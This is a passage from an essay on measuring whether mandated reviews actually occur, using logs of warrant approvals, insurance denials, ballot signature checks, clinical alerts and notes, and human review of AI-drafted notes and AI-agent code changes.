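But the courts' lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because few things would expose a bad approval. A defendant can ask the trial judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but the researchers cite an older study in which such motions succeeded in only 0.69% of 7,500 cases across nine counties. If police search a home and find nothing, there is usually no trial at which to challenge the search. Judges also rarely learn what the searches they approved turned up.

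Judges reviewed warrants quickly before the electronic system existed. In a study published in 1985, observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds, even though the judges knew they were being watched.

The 2019 figures led to a proposal for a state law that would make judges show their reasoning, for example by highlighting the passage that established probable cause. Shaughnessy called it "a solution in search of a problem". Such a rule would have given future analysts better evidence than review times, since a highlighted passage shows at least that the judge found it. The researchers prefer occasional random audits, in which judges review a sample of one another's decisions, and more feedback to judges on their own habits. They advise against a compulsory minimum time, because officers would wait longer while judges might read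 no more. De Figueiredo said on the podcast that Kentucky has gone further than Utah, with specialised warrant courts and, he believed, random audits. Utah's judiciary was still contesting the measurements in April 2026. That month LEAP (2026), a group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, cited the newspaper's first report on the warrants in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

### Cigna's batch denials

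US health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but many state laws and insurance contracts require a doctor to make that judgment. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna had signed such refusals without opening the patients' files.

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company listed tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each one. When a claim's diagnosis did not match the list, software set the claim aside for denial and sent it to a company doctor in a batch. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 claims took about ten seconds. Internal spreadsheets showed that over two months in 2022 the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

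That average does not mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. When one click decides 50 claims, the time for any single claim is simply the batch's time divided by 50. The average is still useful as a limit on the total. Multiplied by 300,000 claims, it comes to 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours of doctors' time. Those hours could have gone in very different ways:

| How the doctors might have spent 100 hours | Claims that received time | Claims that received none |
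|---|---|---|
| The same time on every claim | 300,000 at 1.2 seconds | 0 |
| Half a minute on some claims | 12,000 | 288,000 |
| Two minutes on some claims | 3,000 | 297,000 |

So at most 4% of the claims can have received 30 seconds or more of a doctor's attention. In general, the share of items that received at least T seconds cannot exceed the average time in seconds divided by T. The 4% limit assumes that the spreadsheets captured all of the doctors' work on these claims. It would be too low if doctors had studied the files in another system before signing, but the former employee's account makes that unlikely.

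The average also cannot show whether the denials were wrong. If the list was medically sound and the claim's codes were accurate, a doctor who read the file might have made the same decision. But a file can contain a reason for the test that the code leaves out, and a reviewer would have to open the file to find it.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx covers about 50 common, low-cost tests and procedures, that the software is a simple matching tool that mostly speeds up payment, and that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment. Patients whose claims were denied could appeal, but they received the bill for tests they had already had. Cigna's reply addressed how much harm the system did but did not describe a doctor examining each claim.

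A second ProPublica report, in April 2024, concerned Cigna doctors who review cases one at a time. Debby Day, a former medical director at the company, said managers tracked how many minutes doctors spent on each case, compared their output with expected handling times, and threatened to fire her for being too slow. She said the easiest way to meet the targets was to accept the denial a nurse had drafted. Cigna said it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations and expects thorough, independent reviews. If Day is right, Cigna had the same timing data as its critics and used it to ask doctors to spend less time per case, which complicates any use of the log against individual doctors.

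Patients brought class actions against Cigna in several courts. In the California case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal judge allowed part of the claim to go ahead in March 2025. Under the wording of the patients' insurance plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge found that leaving the decision to an algorithm would conflict with that wording. At that stage a court assumes the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle what Cigna's doctors had done.

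A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers from letting software alone deny coverage on medical grounds and requires a licensed professional to decide. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 sets more specific requirements for the review itself. A medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

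### Ballot signatures in Arizona

In November 2022 Kari Lake lost the election for governor of Arizona to Katie Hobbs by about 17,000 votes. Most Arizonans vote early and return the ballot in a signed envelope. State law requires election officials to compare the signature on the envelope with the one in the voter's registration record before counting the ballot. Lake sued, and one of her claims was that Maricopa County, the state's largest, had not really made this comparison.

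The claim went to trial in May 2023. The main evidence was a log from the county's software, which recorded when each worker moved from one signature to the next. An expert witness for Lake testified that workers had spent less than three seconds on each of about 274,000 signatures, and less than two on about 70,000 of those. He argued that nobody can compare signatures properly at that speed, and that legally no comparison had taken place.

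Judge Peter Thompson rejected the claim a few days later. Lake had set out to prove that the county did no signature verification, but workers she called as witnesses described doing the comparisons, and an elections official described further levels of review for signatures that a first worker had doubted. The judge also found that neither the statute nor the state's election manual sets a minimum time for looking at a signature. He reasoned that a worker needs only a brief look when two signatures are plainly consistent. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2024.

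The judge's second reason would not satisfy everyone, because a law that sets no minimum time still requires a comparison, and at some speed a comparison becomes impossible. Half a second would be hard to defend, but three seconds is not obviously too short for this task. The worker compares only two small images on the same screen, and the eye can make about a dozen stops in that time. Besides the log, Lake's side needed an experiment in which trained workers compared known matches and known mismatches at the recorded speeds. Without one, the court had an expert's opinion about how long the work should take.

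The 274,000 figure counted quick comparisons, not false signatures, though it sounded decisive because it was about 16 times Lake's losing margin. Someone would have had to re-examine a sample of the envelopes to estimate how many of those signatures were false.

### What the rules demanded and what followed

| | Utah warrants | Cigna's PxDx | Arizona signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule demanded | A judge finds probable cause before a search | A doctor decides what is medically necessary | Officials compare two signatures |
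| What the log held | Opening and decision times for each application | Doctors' time and the number of denials, as an average | Seconds per signature |
| What critics argued | Judges did not fully read many applications | Doctors denied claims without opening files | Nobody made a real comparison |
| What followed | Public dispute, with no ruling on the reviews as a whole | Lawsuits and new state laws | The court rejected the claim |

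The strength of each case depended on more than how short the review times were. Cigna's 1.2 seconds and Maricopa County's three seconds are similar, but the Arizona workers had both signatures in front of them, while the Cigna doctors, according to a former colleague, never opened the files. The allegation that files went unopened requires no assumption about how fast a person can work. Lake could not point to a similar failure and had to prove from speed alone that no review had happened.

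Utah's logs fall between the two. They record that a judge opened the affidavit but not how far she scrolled, so an analyst can only argue from the time she spent. That argument works when a judge spent 46 seconds on 2,700 words, but it is unlikely to persuade a court when she spent three minutes. One American court held that five minutes was not too short for a diligent magistrate who already knew some of the facts, and commended him for his promptness. A defence lawyer who points to a short review time still has to show that the warrant lacked probable cause.

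The wording of a rule also determines which test on the log can prove a breach. Arizona's election law requires a signature comparison but doesn't say how long it must take. The state's new insurance law requires an individual review of each denial, so a doctor who signs 50 denials with one click has broken it unless she examined all 50 files beforehand. A log of which files she opened would show whether she could have done so.

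## What logs showed in hospitals

The disputes over warrants, insurance denials and ballots each began with a rule that required a review. Hospital logs also record much reading that no rule requires, so an analyst has to separate it from the required review.

| Kind of review | Does a rule require it? | What the log studies measured |
|---|---|---|
| A supervising doctor co-signs a trainee's note | Yes | Hours until the co-signature |
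| A clinician responds to a pop-up alert | Yes, but the software often accepts a single click | Seconds until the alert closes |
| A clinician checks an AI-drafted note or message | Usually, before signing or sending | Reading time and words changed |
| A clinician reads colleagues' notes | No, colleagues only expect it | Whether anyone opened the note |

Leaving a colleague's note unopened breaks no rule, but a supervisor who co-signs a trainee's note without reading it has done only a nominal review.

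### Who opens colleagues' notes

Doctors and nurses write notes partly to tell colleagues what is happening to a patient. In *Use of electronic clinical documentation*, Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues (2011) used an urban teaching hospital's audit logs to measure how many notes were read. About 16% of all notes had no readers. Other staff never opened 38% of nurses' notes, 16% of notes by attending doctors (the senior doctors responsible for a patient) and 8% of notes by residents (doctors in training).

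As with Cigna's unopened files, these figures don't depend on an assumption about reading speed. But colleagues may have heard the same information at a handover, and the researchers had no observers on the wards to check.

Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, found that staff read notes more often at two University of Washington hospitals. A random sample of 250 daily notes drew 4,036 views, about 16 per note, though some notes may have had none. Staff opened notes signed before noon more often than notes signed in the afternoon, and authors signed 29% of their notes after 4 p.m.

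In *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021) studied 9,775 follow-up visits to 21 eye doctors at a university clinic in Oregon. For each visit, they counted the earlier notes that staff opened from three days before the visit until three days after its record closed. The doctors opened a median of one note per visit and an average of 2.6% of the notes available. In 51.6% of visits, they opened no note from an earlier eye appointment.

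The researchers say that this does not imply inadequate care. Technicians usually reviewed the record first and began the new note, which the doctor then edited. The technicians opened a median of two notes and skipped the earlier eye notes in only 30.5% of visits. Doctors could also see old results through templates that copy them into the new note. The log may have missed summary screens and did not cover separate imaging systems.

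The 2.6% is also a poor measure of effort, because the same amount of reading is a smaller share of a longer record. A doctor who opens only the note from the last visit has opened 10% of a ten-note record and 1% of a hundred-note record. A clinic that wanted to require this reading would have to specify which notes matter, as the benefits office's rule does. An obvious candidate is the note from the most recent visit, which doctors opened in 29.9% of visits and technicians in 41.4%.

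### Supervisors who co-sign trainees' notes

In teaching hospitals, a supervising doctor must attest to a trainee's note by confirming the findings and plan, correcting them where necessary, and co-signing. Madhavan, Tang and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of Documentation Patterns of Trainees and Supervising Physicians Using Data Mining*, extracted seven months of notes from the records of an urban teaching hospital. Supervisors attested to 17,843 of 24,443 notes (73%) within 24 hours and to the other 27% later. Supervisors in surgical specialties were slower than the rest.

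These times are approval latencies, and they have the same weakness as Utah's warrant figures before the state recorded when judges opened applications. The study's shortest category was "within 24 hours", so a co-signature five seconds after the trainee finished counts the same as one that followed an hour of reading. The late attestations are more informative. When a supervisor co-signs two days later, staff have probably carried out much of the trainee's plan, so she can correct the record but may be too late to prevent a mistake. However, she may have examined the patient herself and agreed the plan aloud with the trainee, which the co-signature time would not show.

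An audit log that records every view of a note could show whether supervisors open notes before co-signing. Payne and colleagues had such a log, but they excluded views by doctors on the patient's own team because they assumed those views were part of writing the note. The supervisor who co-signs would normally be on that team.

The data help estimate the minimum time a supervisor needs to read a note before co-signing it. The average daily note had 886 words, which take 82 seconds to read at 650 words a minute. The median note shared 66% of its content with the previous day's note. A supervisor who had read that earlier note would have only about 300 new words to read, which would take 28 seconds at the same speed.

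Using the lower figure would be risky. In the benefits office, the analyst could leave out printed form text because it never changes and is never wrong. But text that a doctor copies from one day to the next goes out of date. In one note, the copied text still described the previous day's surgery as happening "today." A physician who compared 88 pairs of successive notes found that copying had created a risk, usually a minimal one, in 23 of them. A supervisor who read only the new sentences would miss such errors.

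### How long alerts stay open

An interruptive alert is a pop-up window that a clinician must respond to before continuing. *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* explains that US hospitals needed such alerts for drug interactions to qualify for the first stage of Meaningful Use, a federal programme to spread electronic records. The rule did not make doctors follow the alerts, and the paper describes the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, as very high for a decade.

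Alert dwell time is the time between an alert appearing and the clinician closing it. If a warning appears at 14:05:10.0 and the doctor cancels it at 14:05:12.4, its dwell time is 2.4 seconds. This measures review time more reliably than document dwell time does, because an open alert blocks the screen and keeps the doctor from working elsewhere in the same record. She can still walk away from the computer, so researchers usually discard the longest times.

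One study of 25,965 drug-interaction alerts at an American children's hospital found a median dwell time of 8 seconds. Clinicians there spent a median of 7 seconds on the more frequent alerts and 11 seconds on alerts that appeared only once, according to Baysari, Zheng and colleagues in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) found much shorter times for other kinds of alert. They analysed 1,226,644 alerts that 3,796 clinicians saw over 17 months at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, after discarding any that stayed open for more than ten minutes.

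| Alerts closed in | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Under 3 seconds | 67.4% | 38.8% |
| Under 4 seconds | 80.1% | 62.2% |

The study left out drug-interaction alerts because the system could not time them. Its medians of 2.4 seconds for inpatients and 3.6 seconds for outpatients are therefore not comparable with the 8 seconds at the children's hospital.

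Whether three seconds is enough to read an alert depends on its length. One common alert at Duke reminded staff that the patient's eyes were dilated and asked them to offer sunglasses. It has seven words, which an average reader finishes in under two seconds. Another, about a missing dosing weight, has 36 words and takes nine seconds at average speed, or just over three at 650 words a minute. It belongs to the group of inpatient alerts about missing data, which clinicians closed in a median of 2.1 seconds. Few of those who closed the 36-word alert that fast can have read it all that time, though many had probably seen it before.

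Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient safety warnings, which made up about 4% of all alerts, and 2.6 seconds on the rest. A quarter of the inpatient safety warnings closed within 2.3 seconds. Alerts that required a typed answer or a menu choice stayed open longest, with a median of 7.1 seconds for inpatients, but part of that time was spent typing.

The researchers also followed a new alert from its introduction. It appeared when a clinic patient had uncontrolled blood pressure, and the doctor had to choose a reason or a planned response. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. Doctors may have learned where to click, or stopped thinking about the question. Elias and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no data on whether longer dwell times led to better care.

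### An experiment on repetition

Hospital logs cannot show that repetition by itself shortens the time people spend on alerts, because the most frequent alerts may also be the simplest. Baysari and colleagues tested the effect of repetition with 127 university students with no prescribing experience, using the training version of a hospital ordering system. Each student entered 60 prescriptions, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of them depending on the group. All the students then entered the same 20 prescriptions, with the same ten alerts, and the researchers analysed only this second phase.

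| Alerts in the first phase | Median dwell time in the second phase | Correct responses in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of prescriptions | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% of prescriptions | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% of prescriptions | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen few alerts spent about 50% longer on each one than the other two groups did. They were no more accurate, however, and across all the students, time spent on an alert was unrelated to whether they responded correctly.

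This counts against using dwell time as a measure of carefulness, but the experiment is a weak guide to what doctors do. The students had little clinical knowledge, and a longer look may not help someone who doesn't know what a warning means. The researchers had also told the students to work quickly, and nobody checked whether they had read the patient's details.

The students were much better at overriding an irrelevant alert than at cancelling a wrong prescription. Their dwell times also did not depend on whether most of their earlier alerts had been relevant. The researchers suggest this was because nobody told the students whether their responses were right. Hospital doctors rarely get such feedback either, so they may learn only that overriding an alert lets them finish the order sooner.

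### When a quick dismissal is right

Clinicians reply that most alerts deserve a quick dismissal. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 15 clinicians at a Boston hospital and seven people who design or approve its alerts. One clinician explained that opioids often cause itching, which staff had long ago recorded as an allergy in some patients' records. Every new opioid order for one of these patients sets off an allergy warning that the doctor has to dismiss.

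The people who approve alerts worry more about missing something. One of them said colleagues feared that, without an alert, a clinician would overlook a problem and an inspector would cite the hospital. A member of the information systems team considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. But doctors who override an alert have not always ignored it. Baysari and colleagues cite observers who saw doctors override a warning and then discuss it with the patient.

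An invented example shows how little the override rate reveals. Two doctors each receive 100 alerts, of which ten are relevant.

| | Doctor who closes every alert unread | Doctor who reads every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 100 | 90 |
| Irrelevant alerts handled correctly | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Relevant alerts handled correctly | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct responses overall | 90% | 100% |

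The first doctor misses every warning that matters, yet the two doctors' override rates are only ten percentage points apart. To tell the doctors apart, the hospital needs someone with clinical knowledge to judge which alerts were relevant.

A log can help a little by showing what the clinician did next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 non-interruptive alerts, which primary care doctors open when they choose. In 33.8% of cases the doctor went straight to the patient's record. The share was 28.1% for alerts that only gave information and 54.8% for those that recommended a medication, so the doctors seem at least to have noticed which alerts called for action. Alerts that doctors did not follow up at once stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds, long enough to read a short message and decide it needed nothing more.

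### Measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when excessive or irrelevant alerts lead clinicians to stop engaging with alerts, including the ones that matter. Despite many studies, researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Twelve of the reviews reported the number of alerts and ten the override rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

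The researchers propose measuring a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a seasonal rise in workload. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. In the invented example, the doctor who reads nothing still scores 90% overall, which suggests calculating the rate for relevant alerts alone.

Another 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, defines alert fatigue as a raised override rate together with a shift from deliberate to quick, habitual judgment. The first criterion would count overrides of bad alerts as a sign of clinician fatigue, and an override rate cannot show whether judgment has become habitual. For nurses, Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*,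 recommend separate measures for software alerts, alarms from patient monitors, and time. If silenced alarms from loose sensors and dismissed drug warnings were counted together, the total would not show which system needs fixing.

Time alone is unlikely to explain the fatigue. The median clinician in the study by Elias and colleagues saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them. The researchers think the interruptions do more harm than the lost time. But the busiest 5% of clinicians saw 41% of all alerts.

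### Messages drafted by AI

AI tools now draft replies to patients' messages for clinicians to check and send. At a large Dutch teaching hospital, this check was mandatory and the software did not let clinicians send a draft straight away. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues used audit logs to time 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians saw the patient's message and the draft together, then chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. They started from the draft 529 times but kept a substantial part of it (at least a tenth, by the researchers' measure) in only 227 replies.

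Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between last opening the message and starting the reply, against 34 seconds for those who chose a blank page. The extra 19 seconds is enough to read the median draft, which had 53 words and takes about 13 seconds to read at average speed. Clinicians who kept the draft then finished the reply faster, in 74 seconds against 88, so the total time was almost the same (153 seconds against 157). The researchers excluded reading times above ten minutes and writing times above six minutes as a crude cutoff for inactivity.

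The times for drafts of different lengths show more about how clinicians checked them:

| Draft | Median words in draft | Time before starting the reply | Time from starting to sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 34 | 56 s | 43 s |
| Medium | 53 | 53 s | 74 s |
| Long | 100 | 55 s | 145 s |

Clinicians spent no longer before starting the reply when the draft was three times as long. The time they spent after starting rose with the draft's length, so they probably did most of their checking while they edited. An analyst who looked only at the time before starting would have wrongly suspected them of cursory review, because that pattern resembles the caseworker who spends the same time on every refusal.

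Three-quarters of the replies that used a draft substantially took 85 seconds or more in total, so even the fastest quarter mostly left enough time for reading. The clinicians were new to the tool, had just completed compulsory training on it, and sent only about nine messages each, so the figures cannot show what happens after a year of routine use.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which access to AI drafts increased reading time, left writing time unchanged and made the replies longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in live pilots, clinicians seldom used AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use.

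### Notes drafted by AI

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and signs. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors, one scribe cut the time spent in notes by 9.5% and another made no significant difference, according to HealthDay's *AI based ambient scribes may reduce physician documentation time*. A later study of 8,581 clinicians also linked scribes to a modest fall in documentation time, according to HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026).

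Total time in notes combines writing with checking, so if a doctor's total falls by a tenth, she may be typing less, checking less, or both. *For the record*, a review published in September 2026, reports that separate measures of checking are uncommon. It cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, but that figure does not come from the logs of real clinics.

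Researchers know more about what doctors change. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 doctors who volunteered to use an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The supplier counted the words doctors added, removed or replaced, and divided the total by the length of the final note. The median was 9.0% across the 960 notes with data. Doctors signed 143 of them (14.9%) without changing a word. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

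Doctors may have read the notes they left unedited and found nothing to change. The same doctors rated 356 drafts for errors and gave 68% of them a perfect score, so they could have left many more drafts unchanged than the 14.9% they did. But 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it. If such errors were equally common among the 143 unedited notes, doctors would have signed about eight notes containing one. The true number was probably lower, because doctors are more likely to leave a good draft alone.

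Some clinicians hardly edit their AI drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how much they altered the everyday and medical terms in their drafts. It classed 175 of them (84.5%) as moderate editors and 28 (13.5%) as heavy editors. The other four (1.9%) changed none of these terms in any section. The lack of changes is informative only if they signed many notes.

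Most clinicians change the substance of AI-drafted notes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 drafted sections with the final versions. Clinicians deleted an average of 3.4 sentences per section, added 2.6 and replaced 0.8. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits from 200 notes. Of these edits, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders for them, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication, and some fell into several groups. In one, a clinician changed a nonsensical dose of "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Clinicians had edited all 200 notes, so the study shows what careful editing looks like but not how common it is.

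Clinicians also edit for reasons unrelated to checking facts. The same research group interviewed 30 of them for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Some had corrected serious mistakes, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Others had shortened wordy text, added detail to justify a bill, or changed a firm diagnosis to "likely" to protect against legal claims. A doctor can therefore change a third of a note and still miss a wrong dose, or read every word and change nothing.

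Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of notes that doctors leave unedited, because a rise could be an early sign that they are checking less. Also logging how long each draft was open before the doctor signed it would strengthen that signal, because a doctor who signs a 500-word draft unchanged after six seconds has not read it on that screen.

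## What logs showed in code review and approvals of AI agents

Programmers review the work of AI as doctors review AI-drafted notes, but on a larger scale. A coding agent is an AI program that takes a task in plain language, writes the code and runs commands on its own. Many companies require a person to approve each code change before it joins the product, whoever wrote it, and some agents also ask their user's permission before running a command. Both kinds of approval are logged.

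### The pull request and its record

A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project's shared code. A hosting platform such as GitHub shows the reviewer which lines the author added and removed. The reviewer can comment on single lines, ask for changes or approve, while automated tests run on the new version. Many organisations set the platform to block a merge until someone other than the author approves the change.

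In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes such a rule at Bashi AI, a London startup where he leads a team of three engineers. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how firms protect customers' data, and offered the approvals as evidence that a second person examines each change. A GitHub approval records an account, the exact version of the code, a state such as "approved", and a time. It does not record when the reviewer opened the change, the same gap as in Utah's warrant records before March 2017.

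When a log has no opening time, analysts often use approval latency instead, which mostly measures time spent in the queue, as it did for the insurer's two claims. In code review, even the starting point of that measurement is unreliable because, as Manji points out, developers sometimes open a pull request before they have finished the work.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tried to predict time to merge from data available on the platform when a change arrives, such as its size. The model explained only 12% of the variation, and its predictions were off by 24 hours on average. The paper attributes this to factors that have little to do with the code, including the length of the reviewer's queue, waiting for tests, and who is at work that day. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) counts comments and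 reviews instead, because earlier research had found only a weak link between a change's size and its time to merge.

### Reviewers who saw more AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether reviewers become less careful as they see more code from AI agents. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that agents submitted to open-source projects, and studied the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and sorted the full set into ten groups by the reviewer's experience.

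| Measure | Start | End | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | Earlier and later half |
| Median latency | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Earlier and later half |
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |

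The approval rate rose for 52% of the reviewers and fell for 28%. The rates look low because most reviews in the first tenth only commented, without approving or requesting changes. The rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests, so a pull request that gets two rounds of comments and then an approval adds one approval in three reviews. If later pull requests need only one round of comments, the rate rises to one in two, even though the reviewer eventually approves every pull request.

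Yu and colleagues think the changes waited longer in a growing queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. Treating latency as effort would instead suggest that reviewers had become three times as careful. The fall in comments fits the queue explanation, but the data do not include the time anyone spent looking at code.

Among other checks, the researchers tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. For each reviewer, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers, and the date had almost no effect on average. This check is limited because a reviewer's review count and the date rise together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to tell their effects apart. The model also could not use 57 reviewers whose decisions never varied, including five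 who had approved everything, the pattern most relevant to an analyst looking for rubber-stamping.

Changes did not get smaller over the period, so reviewers were not just approving shorter ones. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a long change can consist of repetitive edits.

For comparison, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025 reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's, at 30.7% against 37.8%. By June the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1% and the rate for agents' changes was about ten percentage points higher, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. The comparison covers reviewers as a group because only 26 had reviewed enough agents' code in both periods to be followed individually.

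Yu and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks rules out an improvement in the agents' code. They had no direct measure of its quality, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. Better agents would produce the same gap between agents' and people's approval rates. Approval also rose by similar amounts for three agents among people who had reviewed code from more than one. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but it could also have happened if the three agents improved at about the same pace.

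Their main argument for habituation is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. They reason that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. But a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a sound change, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments without any loss of care. Deciding between the two explanations requires counting the faults that reviewers let through, for example by planting known errors.

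The researchers suggest that teams take a second look at long runs of approvals by one person. The length that prompts this should depend on the reviewer's usual approval rate. For example, someone who rightly approves nine changes in ten has a 12% chance of approving any given 20 in a row.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the effect of volume at a mid-sized business software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later the company had roughly reached that goal, and about 90% of new pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

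Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84% and overtook the human share soon after the announcement.

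Those percentages alone don't show how the amount of reviewing changed, so the table applies them to 100 pull requests before the growth and the corresponding 310 after it to give rough figures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. This is consistent with the study's finding that the median reviewer wrote about three such reviews a month throughout. Approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. It seems that reviewers did as much detailed reviewing as before, and that the extra work was approved without comment, left to AI tools, or not reviewed at all. Naito's inequality predicts something like this when volume triples but reviewers'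 time does not.

A reviewer who approved a pull request without comment may still have read it carefully, and a pull request without a human reviewer did not necessarily break a rule. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

At the same company, latency improved because fewer pull requests went through detailed human review. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge, and that figure fell in 2026. For pull requests that received a human comment, it was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the growth.

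He and colleagues removed automated accounts, which produced about 38% of the review records, so that a tool responding within seconds would not count as the first reviewer. They then divided each pull request's life into writing, waiting for a first human response, and the time from that response to the merge. AI-authored changes spent about 20% longer in the last phase than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers at this company apparently did not approve AI-authored code more readily than other code. This is compatible with the open-source data, in which the same reviewers commented less as the months passed.

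The logs showed no sign that developers had to undo or repair more changes, which should have happened if thinner review had let many more faults through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one declined slightly. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes opened a bug fix in the same project within a week more often than other developers did, but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same margin, so they were busier overall.

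These results are evidence against the simple view that less human review quickly causes harm, but they are coarse. The researchers could not tell whether a fix concerned the earlier change, and neither measure captures security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people used to catch, or silent approvals may never have caught many.

### How much agent-written code people review

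Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews on 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. They found no recorded review on 61% of them and only reviews by other AI agents on another 23%. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

The low rate of human participation seems to reflect the projects more than whether an agent or a person opened the pull request. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a test, compared with under 2% on people's changes.

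The researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, but noted that a maintainer may have inspected it without commenting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, this rule would have counted about half of all pull requests as unreviewed even though a person had approved them.

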